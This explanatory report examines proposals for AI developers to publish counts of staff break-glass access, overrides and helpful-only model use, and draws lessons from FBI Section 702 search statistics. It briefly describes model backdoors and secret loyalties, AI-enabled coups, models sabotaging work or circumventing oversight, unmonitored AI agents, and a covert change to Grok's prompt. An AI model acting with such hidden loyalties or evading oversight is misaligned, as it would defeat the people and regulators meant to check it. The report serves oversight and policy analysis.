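# Public reporting on privileged access at AI developers

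## Privileged access and the problem of who checks the last overseer

Privileged access is permission to do things on a computer system that ordinary staff and users cannot do. At a company that develops AI models, it includes permission to read a model's weights, change the logs that record what staff do, and run a model without its safeguards. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some staff need these permissions for their work, but they can also use them to get around controls that apply to everyone else.

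Public reporting on privileged access is a proposal for restraining the people who have it. A developer would regularly publish how many times its staff used this access, much as governments and technology companies publish counts of surveillance requests. These transparency reports would give totals but no details of individual cases. Their readers would be the last check on the company, after its security staff, board, auditors and any regulator.

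### The basic terms

Some writers use "privileged access" more narrowly. Google (2025) applies it to occasions when its staff access a cloud customer's data. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses it for the ability of people inside a company to use an AI system before its release. Both uses fall within the wider sense. A typical case at an AI developer is a researcher who runs a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Stix and colleagues explain that companies experiment with such models and keep them from the public because users could misuse them.

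Standing access is privileged access that a person holds all the time. For example, an engineer with standing access to the storage holding the weights could open it at any time without making a request or getting a second person's approval. By contrast, Google says its staff have no access to customer data by default. To get temporary access, they must give a justification, such as a support ticket number, and get a colleague's approval. This process leaves a record of requests that someone can count, which standing access does not.

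*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by the Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, defines break-glass access as a mechanism that lets people into a system in an emergency by bypassing the authorisation system completely. Staff are supposed to record each use and review it afterwards. OpenAI lacked such a mechanism during an outage on 11 December 2024. According to its account of the outage, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, a new monitoring service overloaded the control plane, the part of the system through which engineers administer the server clusters. The engineers identified the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the faulty service, and the overload had locked them out of it. Full recovery took more than four hours, and OpenAI promised to build break-glass mechanisms so that its engineers could reach the control plane under any circumstances.

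An override is a decision by an authorised person to set aside a safeguard, a block or someone else's refusal. If a monitoring system halts a training run and the head of research orders it to resume before anyone has found the cause, that is an override. The same order from someone without the authority would be a breach. In May 2025 someone changed the prompt (the standing instructions) of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review.

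A developer can remove much of this access, but some is still needed for outages, safety research and incident response. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its released models carry filters that block the writing of exploits, while the outside specialists who test its models' hacking ability work with reduced safeguards. If the filters blocked their tests, these specialists would learn little about whether a model can write an exploit. In incident response, when Google's detectors flag a customer's virtual machine for possible bitcoin mining, staff have to look inside it to find the malware. Someone investigating a suspected theft of model weights would likewise have to read records that are closed to most colleagues.

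The privileged access that remains can be small. Google reserves direct access to its production services for emergencies and audits the pattern of requests to remove the need for them. Grants for its most basic services are so rare that a security team checks every one. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated use of break-glass (emergency) access for the same task as a sign that engineers lack a safer tool for it.

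### Why insiders matter

An insider is an employee, executive, contractor or partner who has legitimate access and may misuse it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, for example, that a few vendor contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work.

AI developers worry about insiders, as every company with valuable data does, but their staff may also be able to use capabilities that nobody outside can buy. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top model at the time, and had no plan to release it. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own report, which describes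 the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Among the lapses Anthropic disclosed in that report, the post lists an instance of unrestricted AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer independently) running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. This is evidence of a gap in monitoring, but not that anyone exploited it.

The fewer people who can use a model, the fewer there are to notice misuse. Stix and colleagues expect "little to no meaningful oversight" if only a company's leadership has access and non-disclosure agreements are strong.

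Some insiders could also alter a model. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns of secret loyalties, in which an attacker trains a model to covertly advance the attacker's interests wherever it is used. IAPS considers simple backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour, already feasible. It judged that models did not yet have the awareness and independence that a full secret loyalty requires, but might soon. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how exclusive use of models and secret loyalties could lead to the seizure of a state, and calls for security that holds even against senior executives. A few people with unlogged use of the strongest models, or the ability to change whom those models serve, could gain power that no one else can check.

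The known cases fall far short of that. Stix and colleagues recount that before the May incident, Grok's prompt at one point contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation", which an xAI engineer seems to have confirmed. Both changes affected a chatbot that answers the public, so outsiders had a chance of noticing. They have no such chance when a model runs only inside the company, and they wouldn't notice an employee using an unchanged model for his own purposes.

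### The regress of overseers

The obvious check on an administrator who can read the weights is a log of what she does. But break-glass access often opens a general-purpose session in which the user can do almost anything, and as Barrett and colleagues point out, a log entry recording that she opened the session reveals very little about what she did in it. An insider who knows the system can easily defeat many of the tools that record such sessions. Someone also has permission to change the log, and that person may be the administrator herself.

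A reviewer has to read the log and ask about odd entries. The reviewer must understand the work well enough to tell a repair from a theft, so the job usually falls to a teammate or a manager. Barrett and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a peer is well placed to notice that a colleague keeps using break-glass access to reach something she does not need. But the peer may also be her friend, or may want the company to look good. Where nobody cares much about auditing, reviewers end up approving entries without properly checking them.

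An outside auditor has no personal ties to the team, but Barrett and colleagues observe that he may want the client to hire him again. A regulator could check the auditor, but then somebody has to check the regulator, who has a budget to defend and may want a later career in the industry. If the insider is an executive rather than an administrator, the chain of oversight is weaker from the start, because the reviewer works for him and his company pays the auditor.

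The Roman poet Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves, and the economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz (2007) describes an "infinite regress of guardians" and notes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He also explains why good rules still need guards. He disputes that a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only his own strategy, is self-enforcing, as economists sometimes call it. That is true only if players keep to the legal moves, and in practice they can also make illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones, given the actual consequences of each. An administrator who can delete the record of a session has a move that the access policy does not mention, and the policy restrains her only if she is likely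 to be penalized for it.

Hurwicz nonetheless thought Juvenal too gloomy and offered several ways out. Some devices enforce a rule without a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. At an AI developer, however, whoever installs such a device can presumably also remove it. Hurwicz also pointed to people he called intervenors, who are honest and have the standing to make others behave, though he thought them rare. Guards can also stand in a circle, so that the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This works if being watched makes the guards honest, which it may not do if all three answer to the same chief executive.

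His remaining solution relies on voters. If both the guards and their supervisors are corrupt, citizens can vote out any supervisors who hold elected office. This gives those supervisors a reason to keep the guards honest. Nobody needs to oversee the voters, because they are protecting themselves.

### The public as the last overseer

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who died in 1832, gave the public the role of last overseer. Tyler's *Jeremy Bentham on open government and privacy* describes what Bentham called the Public Opinion Tribunal: anyone in the world who takes an interest in what officials do. It has no fixed membership and no organisation, and Bentham regarded it as a useful fiction. The case for making the public the last overseer of an AI developer rests on three premises.

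An executive who wants to avoid scrutiny can influence a reviewer, an auditor or a regulator by putting pressure on whoever controls that overseer's job, fee or budget. Nobody has that kind of control over the public at large, and an executive cannot dismiss the public.

*The public is too large to bribe.* An insider can silence a reviewer by buying or frightening one person, but to silence the public he would have to reach everyone who might read the figures and object. This premise is only partly true. Because the public is so large, each person has very little reason to read the figures, and in practice only a few journalists, researchers and campaigners do this work. A company can court or hire some of them, but it cannot stop others from taking their place.

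*The public can prompt others to act.* Readers of a worrying figure can press legislators for an inquiry, go to court, or stop buying from the company, and the company's own staff may also read the figure and refuse to cooperate. The argument is weaker for a company than for a state, however. Hurwicz's voters can remove the supervisors, and in Tyler's account Bentham's electors could dismiss ministers and judges, but nobody outside an AI company can vote out its chief executive. The public has to act through other people, which is slower, and those people will want better grounds than a rise in the figure.

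If the premises hold, the chain of overseers ends. But the premises don't explain how the public learns anything, a gap Bentham recognized. Tyler describes publicity as the tribunal's sole immediate weapon, so Bentham wanted the law to require officials to produce the information the tribunal needed, and he wanted inspection to extend to private establishments. Without such a duty, the public sees only what the people being overseen choose to show. At an AI developer, the people with privileged access may also control the log, the counting and the text of the report.

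Anthropic openly removed passages from the public version of a risk report because they might help someone misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets. It showed the passages to an internal team and to technical staff more broadly, promised them to some external reviewers, and asked those reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is sensible, but it means the public relies on overseers from the middle of the chain to learn whether it is missing anything important. xAI went further after the May incident and, according to the statement VentureBeat printed, began to publish Grok's prompts so that anyone could review each change. However, readers cannot tell from the published text whether Grok is running on the same text.

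### What a published count has to survive

Two questions therefore decide what public reporting is worth. Does publication change what insiders do? And can anyone outside the company check the numbers?

To check a number is to check two separate properties. A count is accurate if it equals what the log contains. It is complete if the log contains every event that should be in it. Suppose that a developer had four events to report in March:

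1. An engineer uses break-glass access during an outage. The event is in the log.
2. A researcher runs a helpful-only model. The event is in the log.
3. An executive overrides a block on a training run. The event is in the log.
4. An administrator copies model weights from a machine that keeps no log. The event is not in the log.

The company publishes the figure 3. An auditor who recounts the log will confirm that it is accurate, and anyone with a copy of the log could have shown the error if the company had published 2. But the figure is incomplete, because an administrator copied weights from a machine without a log. No recount can reveal that copying, which gave the administrator good reason to choose that machine.

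## What AI developers are asked to publish and what they publish now

The company in the March example published a count of events. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to calling for such a count, but none calls for developers to count break-glass uses or overrides. They mostly call for reporting on how many people hold access and what a company does with its models, and they differ on how much of this the public should see.

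### The proposals

The broadest request comes from Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups, which asks developers to disclose who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute (the processing power the systems run on). The amount of compute matters because a list of users would not distinguish an executive who asks a model one question from one who has thousands of copies working for him. Forethought expects that outsiders with this information will be more likely to notice illegitimate use and act on it.

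Forethought would ideally make all of this public. But it accepts that disclosure can endanger national security, help people misuse a model or give away intellectual property, so for high-stakes uses such as military work and AI research it recommends two versions. Trusted outsiders would get the full information and the public would get a redacted copy. The outsiders include officials, legislators from every major party, AI safety institutes and independent auditors, and Forethought would also inform a significant number of the developer's own employees. The auditors would need enough access to verify that the information is accurate and the redactions are appropriate. Forethought does not specify a unit or a reporting period, so a developer could answer the question "who?" with names, job titles or a single number.

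Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turn the general request into a table of fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They ask about any model that a developer uses for what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the company also sells the model. The last question is who has access, which a developer would answer by giving the approximate number of employees, their seniority and any tiers of restriction. Charnock and colleagues think this would help outsiders assess insider risk and see how few people control a powerful system. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

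They also recognise that companies may not answer all fifteen questions, so they choose four that promise a significant benefit at little cost or risk:

1. Which worrying model behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond to them?
2. How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and by what methods?

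None of the four questions asks about staff access. The fourth is somewhat relevant to insiders, since anyone who wants to give a model a secret loyalty has to tamper with its training, but Charnock and colleagues justify it by the danger of errors or sabotage in work that AI systems produce. A company that answered only these four would disclose a good deal about its models without saying how many people can use them. Even a company that answered all fifteen could publish just a high-level summary of who has access and share the details only with regulators and trusted third parties.

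A third proposal goes further into the matter of insiders. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from IAPS, ask developers to show that neither a misbehaving model nor a malicious insider has the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. For an insider's opportunity, they want the following:

- the criteria for each kind of access, such as querying a model, fine-tuning it (training it further) or reading its weights
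- the approximate number of employees and contractors at each tier
- the number who can use versions with reduced safety filters, such as helpful-only models

Under motive, Delaney and colleagues also ask for any instance in which staff disregarded security protocols, maliciously or not, and for aggregate figures such as the number of people the company flagged as possible risks. These items are the closest to a count of events, but they would still miss much of what a report on privileged access should cover. For example, an engineer who properly uses break-glass access during an outage violates no protocol, and neither does a chief executive who overrides a safeguard when company policy allows him to.

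All of this would go to the regulator in a confidential annex. Delaney and colleagues reason that a malicious insider could exploit details of access criteria, monitoring and vetting, and they compare the annex to the results of penetration tests (simulated attacks on a company's systems), which companies rarely publish. That is a good reason to keep a description of the monitoring system secret. The guide treats a headcount the same way, though the reason is weaker there because a headcount reveals little about how to avoid being caught.

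Stix and colleagues would tell the public least. Before a company starts using a model internally, an independent board would decide who may use it and under what conditions, and record this in a usage policy. Staff with access would see the policy, and so might a government agency if national security were at stake. The general public would learn only such things as whether a board exists, who sits on it and how oversight works, partly because Stix and colleagues worry that more detail could spur rival companies to race. The board could review usage daily and audit permissions regularly, which would give it much of the information needed for a public count, but Stix and colleagues don't propose that it publish one.

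A regular public count of break-glass uses and overrides therefore has to combine parts of these schemes. Forethought supplies the focus on how people use AI systems and the idea of a public version. The quarterly schedule and the request for numbers come from Charnock and colleagues and from the IAPS guide. The unit of reporting is new, because none of the four proposals uses the individual emergency login or the individual order to set aside a safeguard.

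### People with access and uses of access

The choice of unit matters because a headcount doesn't measure how people use their access. Suppose that 40 people at a company are allowed to run a helpful-only model. The headcount is 40 whether they ran it twice in the quarter or 2,000 times. It is still 40 if one of them ran it every night for his own purposes, or if an executive without access ordered a subordinate to run it. A headcount is especially unsuited to break-glass access, since the people who use it may hold no special access the rest of the time.

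But the company can take a headcount from the system that grants permissions, without relying on anyone to have logged what they did. In the March example, the count of events missed the administrator who copied the weights. A headcount of people able to read the weights would have included her if the company knew that the machine held a copy. It would not have revealed the theft, but an investigator could have used it to see how many people to question.

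### Whether developers would report honestly

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm what a company reports about its internal models without access to those models and the systems around them, so a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators and others can use if a company's claims later prove incomplete or false.

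A penalty for false statements works only if someone discovers the falsehood. A false claim about a model's capabilities has a fair chance of being discovered, because the company may release the model and outsiders can then test it. Outsiders can't check a count of overrides this way, so a false count would probably come to light only through an employee who spoke up or an investigator who could read the logs.

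Charnock and colleagues also give evidence against their own conclusion. They expect companies to be reluctant to disclose weak internal processes. They add that pressure to publish could discourage a developer from examining its own practices too closely, in case it finds something it would have to disclose. A developer can easily avoid examining privileged access by logging less of it. Its published count would then be low, but still an accurate count of what it logged.

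### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical provisions on internal use. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, with redactions where necessary. The framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must follow its framework, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the commitments in it.

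Developers must also give each state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal-use risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public gets the plan but not this periodic account of the remaining risk. Both laws leave developers wide discretion over the contents of these documents, so neither has to include a figure for staff access, such as how many people can read the model weights.

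Some laws separately require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which cover accidents and attacks. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws with this requirement. In California the deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports cover only serious incidents that someone has noticed, so they leave out routine use of privileged access and undiscovered misuse. Companies and regulators may also disagree about what qualifies. LawAI thought it "far from clear" whether a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, triggered any of these laws.

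The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by the models themselves. They must also give the European AI Office, though not the public, descriptions of all their security mitigations and of how they have used and expect to use each model, including to develop other models. The code binds only the companies that sign it, although other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues consider it arguable, but not certain, that the code applies to purely internal use.

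Congress may add to these duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals pending in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn about staff access directly. None would displace stronger state laws.

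The bills all address the testing and control of models. A model can pass every evaluation before its release while someone inside the company runs a different version without safeguards. An executive branch order may address this problem sooner. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Whether these auditors can examine privileged access will depend on what records the companies have to show them.

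### What companies publish now

Anthropic has a public page of half-yearly counts, part of its Transparency Hub. The latest figures, in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026:

| What Anthropic counted | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million |
| Appeals against bans | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 42,000 |
| Child-safety reports to NCMEC | 15,079 |

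NCMEC is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also links to separate reports on government requests for user data, the latest covering the second half of 2025, and to a content moderation report that EU law requires.

The page's figures cover what users did, how Anthropic responded, and what it passed on to a child-protection body, but they include no count of staff access. The range of subjects seems to have changed little in the previous eight months. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the hub as covering banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and requests from law enforcement.

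Readers can only partly check the child-safety figures. Anthropic divides the reports into three groups: 12,614 made by matching files against known material, 2,018 made with a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 concerning other offences such as grooming. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the total. There may be an innocent reason, such as a category that the page leaves out, but only someone with access to the records can explain the discrepancy. If a developer published only a single total for break-glass access, readers could not do even this much checking, because there would be no parts to add up.

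Other developers publish similar material about people outside the company. OpenAI and Google both report how many government requests for user data they receive. OpenAI's disclosures about its own staff and systems are mostly descriptive. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's accounts of how it monitors internal coding agents, what its safety oversight and security incident teams do, and how employees can raise concerns. These accounts help readers learn whether a control exists, but they do not show how often someone has bypassed it.

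Companies sometimes publish figures about internal use. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview, and that it set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before deploying it widely inside the company. Confidentiality is therefore not a reason to withhold every internal figure. Companies may be more willing to publish productivity gains, which help promote the model, than counts of overrides, which could prompt awkward questions. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond current industry practice, particularly on insider threats.

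Customers and evaluators can learn things that the public can't. Google and Anthropic, for example, offer some customers records of staff access to those customers' own data. These records are designed to cover only that access, so a customer would not learn from them that an engineer had copied the weights of the model the customer was paying for. Evaluators see more of the company itself. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic shared existing internal documents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its questions about sabotage risk. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This access was to the models rather than to records of who had been using them, though an evaluator embedded in a company might obtain both.

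### Insiders in company security standards

A company that could reliably stop its own staff from misusing privileged access would have less need to report on it. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, openly says that it cannot. In 2025 it adopted its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that might help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. The standard is meant partly to make the models' weights hard to steal, but the 2025 version's scope excluded insiders with access to systems that handle the weights.

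Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, states that sophisticated insiders remain out of scope for ASL-3 because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, was issued the same month. It names sabotage as a danger, but it refers to sabotage by an AI system.

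Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 also discusses internal deployment mainly as a setting where a model might undermine human control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further and calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious actors inside and outside the company. This is a stated aim, however, and outsiders cannot tell from it which employees the safeguards would stop.

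In 2025, Anthropic's standard left out people who work with systems that handle the weights, although they are among the people whose actions a count of privileged access is supposed to expose. Delaney and colleagues argue that openness about the state of a company's defences is more valuable because sophisticated insiders are difficult to stop. However, someone skilled enough to get weights past the company's security may also be able to keep the copying out of its log.

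The table below compares what each kind of recipient would get under the proposals with what it gets now. The right-hand column includes both legal duties and voluntary practice, so not every developer provides everything in it.

| Recipient | What the proposals would add | What the recipient gets now |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A redacted or high-level account of internal use, possibly with the rough number and seniority of staff who have access | Safety frameworks, redacted risk reports, and counts of banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government data requests |
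| Regulator | Headcounts by tier of access, the number of staff with reduced-safeguard models, and breaches of security protocols | Confidential summaries of internal-use risk, reports of serious incidents and, in the EU, descriptions of model use and security |
| Customer | The document that describes how the developer trained the model to behave | From some companies, records of staff access to the customer's own data |
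| Evaluator | Access deep enough to verify the developer's disclosures and judge its redactions | Internal models and selected documents, by agreement with the developer |

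## What government surveillance reports show about published counts

Technology companies and governments have published counts of surveillance for more than a decade. The companies count the demands that governments send them, while the intelligence agencies count what their own staff do. A developer that reported its own break-glass uses and overrides would also be counting its own staff's actions, so the agencies' figures are the better test of the proposal.

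### Company reports and government reports

Google started publishing counts of government demands in 2010, on a web page showing how often governments in each country had asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. Twitter followed in 2012 and Microsoft in early 2013. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents describing how the agency obtained data from American internet companies. Those companies wanted to show customers how few accounts the government had asked about. Within a year Facebook, Yahoo, Apple, Verizon and AT&T were also publishing counts. The US government let them report national security demands only in broad ranges.

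A company has little reason to understate how many government demands it receives. A high number embarrasses the government more than the company, because the government made the demands. The government also has its own record of them.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, began publishing figures on the agencies' surveillance in June 2014. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the thirteenth edition, includes counts of court orders, foreign targets (349,823 under one programme in 2025) and the times the NSA revealed an American's identity to another agency. Congress has required many of these figures since 2015. But the government is reporting on itself, and nobody outside it has records to check some of the figures against.

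### The FBI's searches for Americans

One series in the ODNI reports is especially close to a count of privileged access. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The collection also includes emails that Americans send to those foreigners. FBI staff can search the part of the collection they hold using an American's name, email address or phone number, without a warrant. "American" here includes permanent residents and US companies as well as citizens.

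Congress originally exempted the FBI from reporting how many of these searches it ran. ODNI declassified the figures anyway, starting with those for 2021. The table takes its latest figures from the newest edition and those for earlier years from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Each year runs from December to November.

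| Year | FBI searches for Americans | What changed |
|---|---:|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Searches included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One investigation produced huge batches of searches; the FBI reversed the default in June and August |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New penalties from June; written reasons before each search from September |
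| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law required approval for each search from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the new law |

On these figures, the FBI cut its searches by 99.8% in three years. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* reports a smaller drop, of 94% between 2022 and 2025. Several other things changed at the same time, so the totals alone don't show that agents became far more careful with Americans' data, though some may have.

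### Why the number fell

The FBI used to count repeated searches separately. Starting with the 2022 figures, it counted each search term once, no matter how many times or by how many staff it was used. In ODNI's illustration, six searches that use three different terms count as three. The result still isn't a number of people, because staff may search for one person by name, passport number and several email addresses.

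The new counting rule appears to have lowered the FBI's 2022 total by about 40%. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the searches, says the FBI reported around 200,000 after it changed the default, which appears to be the 2022 total with duplicates left in. The article attributes the later fall to 57,094 in 2023 to the change in counting, but ODNI dates that change to the 2022 figures, so the 2022 figure of 119,383 and the 2023 figure are comparable. The 2021 figure in the table also seems to have had its duplicates removed, since the FBI's original half-yearly totals add up to 3,394,053. The new rule therefore explains very little of the drop between 2021 and 2022.

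Another rule inflates the figures. FBI staff can run many search terms as a batch, and if only one term in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts 50 searches for Americans. ODNI explains that this is partly to make sure the protections for Americans apply to the whole batch. This cautious approach makes the count a poor measure of how many Americans the FBI looked up.

The software default had a larger effect. Until the summer of 2021, a search in the FBI's systems covered Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI had chosen this setting so staff would not miss a threat, but many searched the data without intending to or knowing they had. The FBI then reversed the setting, so users had to choose to include the data. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives the count as 3,171,012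 for the first half of 2021 and 223,041 for the second, a fall of 93%.

That comparison exaggerates what the new default achieved. According to a footnote in the same report, almost all of the first-half total came from one user's batch searches concerning possible American victims of Russian attempts to break into critical infrastructure. In June the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more, which would have reduced the total regardless of the default. Comparing 2020 with 2022 avoids the Russian case, and the count still fell by 86%. The new default and the batch rule probably account for most of this. Both were good for privacy, because fewer searches touched Americans' messages, but a drop in accidental searches doesn't show that FBI staff became more restrained.

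Changes in conduct better explain the fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024. The default and the counting method stayed the same throughout. In 2023 the FBI introduced escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence. In April 2024 the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search for an American in advance, except in emergencies.

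But the software changed again in this period. Until September 2023, staff could search Section 702 data through a tool that covered many databases at once. The FBI then removed the data from that tool, before the 2024 counting year began in December. Part of that year's 90% drop may have occurred because staff stopped making searches they used to make because the data was already in the tool they were using.

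Nobody has worked out how much each change contributed to the decline. The Inspector General reports that neither the FBI, nor the Justice Department lawyers who oversee it, nor the Inspector General's own office has analysed it. Witnesses suggested several causes, including paperwork, fatigue with audits, and fear of discipline, which some staff called "FISA jail". Most of this was second-hand, and none of the witnesses who ran searches said they were reluctant to do so. The Justice Department also told the Oversight Board of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff were reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. That would lower the count without improving the privacy of the people whose messages they read.

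Publication can hardly have caused the largest fall, because the FBI reversed the default in mid-2021 and the public first saw a count in 2022. The FBI made the change on instructions from the Justice Department's leadership, after years of criticism from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret.

### The searches nobody counted

The count did not include uses of a filter in the FBI's main system for Section 702 data. After running an ordinary search, a user could choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target and bring up their messages. The filter dates from 2014. The FBI considered it a way to sort results, so the system didn't record each use or require a reason or approval.

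Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed the filter in August 2024. They had no access to the system, but they sometimes watched FBI staff use it during visits to field offices. They alerted the court, and in February 2025 they concluded that each use was a new search, because the system ran a fresh query with the chosen person's account as the search term. If that person was an American, the search should have had a written reason and an approval, and it should have been counted. The FBI switched the filter off that month and later restored it in a form that records every use, but nobody can reconstruct the earlier uses.

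The Oversight Board's staff, who issued their report without a vote because the Board lacked a quorum, judge that the risk to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter returned only messages that the first search had already found. That limits how much extra information the FBI could see, but a count of searches for Americans should still include uses of the filter. The first search might concern a foreigner and return thousands of messages, and picking one American out of them is what such a count is supposed to record.

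The number of uncounted filter searches could be large compared with the published count. Between 1,500 and 2,500 people at the FBI searched Section 702 data in the year after RISAA passed. If each of them had used the filter on an American once a month, they would have run between 18,000 and 30,000 such searches that year. The published figure for 2024 was 5,518, although it leaves out repeated terms, so the two aren't quite comparable. Actual use of the filter may have been far lower. As Just Security points out, the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The totals for earlier years are also unknown, because the filter was ten years old when the lawyers noticed it. Some of the increase in 2025 may come from filter searches that the FBI had started to count.

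The Justice Department's lawyers consulted ODNI while assessing the filter and reached their conclusion in February 2025. ODNI published the figure of 5,518 that spring without warning readers about the problem. The 2026 edition explains at length how the FBI counts its searches but does not mention the filter either. An official account became public in September 2025, when ODNI released a redacted version of the court's March opinion.

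The problem may have recurred. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement for these searches, relays newspaper reports about a classified court opinion from March 2026. The court reportedly found that the FBI had been using another such filter and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. If so, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete. The American Prospect (2026) credits the *New York Times* with revealing the ruling, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued ODNI to obtain the opinion. The programme continues under the same ruling. Section 702's repeal took effect in June 2026, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, the government may continue the programme under existing court orders for up to a year after they were issued.

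A recorded search can also be left out of the count, because the person who runs it decides whether to label it as a search for an American. Justice Department reviewers found more than 60,000 wrong labels in 2021, and over 90% of them marked a search for an American as a search for someone else. The labels have since improved. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) cites a quarterly report with 2,275 searches for Americans and 56 that staff had wrongly labelled as searches for someone else, though the court still wanted better records.

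These labels also limit the audits. RISAA required the Justice Department to check every search that the FBI identifies as a search for an American, and in the first year 98.66% of those searches complied with the rules. Reviewers check only a sample of the rest. The compliance rate therefore applies only to searches that staff had labelled as the rules require, and it doesn't cover the filter.

Occasionally a reader can reject an implausible figure without seeing any records. In 2021 the Justice Department reported that over three months the FBI had made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court replied that this "strains credulity". It knew enough about the FBI's work to expect some such searches, but an ordinary reader would not have known this. Even the court could tell only that zero was probably wrong, and not what the correct number was.

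### The 2007 review of national security letters

A national security letter is an FBI demand for records, such as phone bills or bank statements, that doesn't need a judge's approval. The FBI had to tell Congress how many letters it issued, and took the figures from a headquarters database. In 2006 Congress ordered the Justice Department's Inspector General to review how the FBI used the letters.

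*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters*, published in March 2007, checked whether the letters in 77 investigative case files at four field offices were also in the database. The files contained about 17% more letters than the database did. They also contained about 22% more requests, which are counted separately because one letter can ask for records on several phone numbers. The review concluded that the FBI had significantly understated to Congress its use of the letters.

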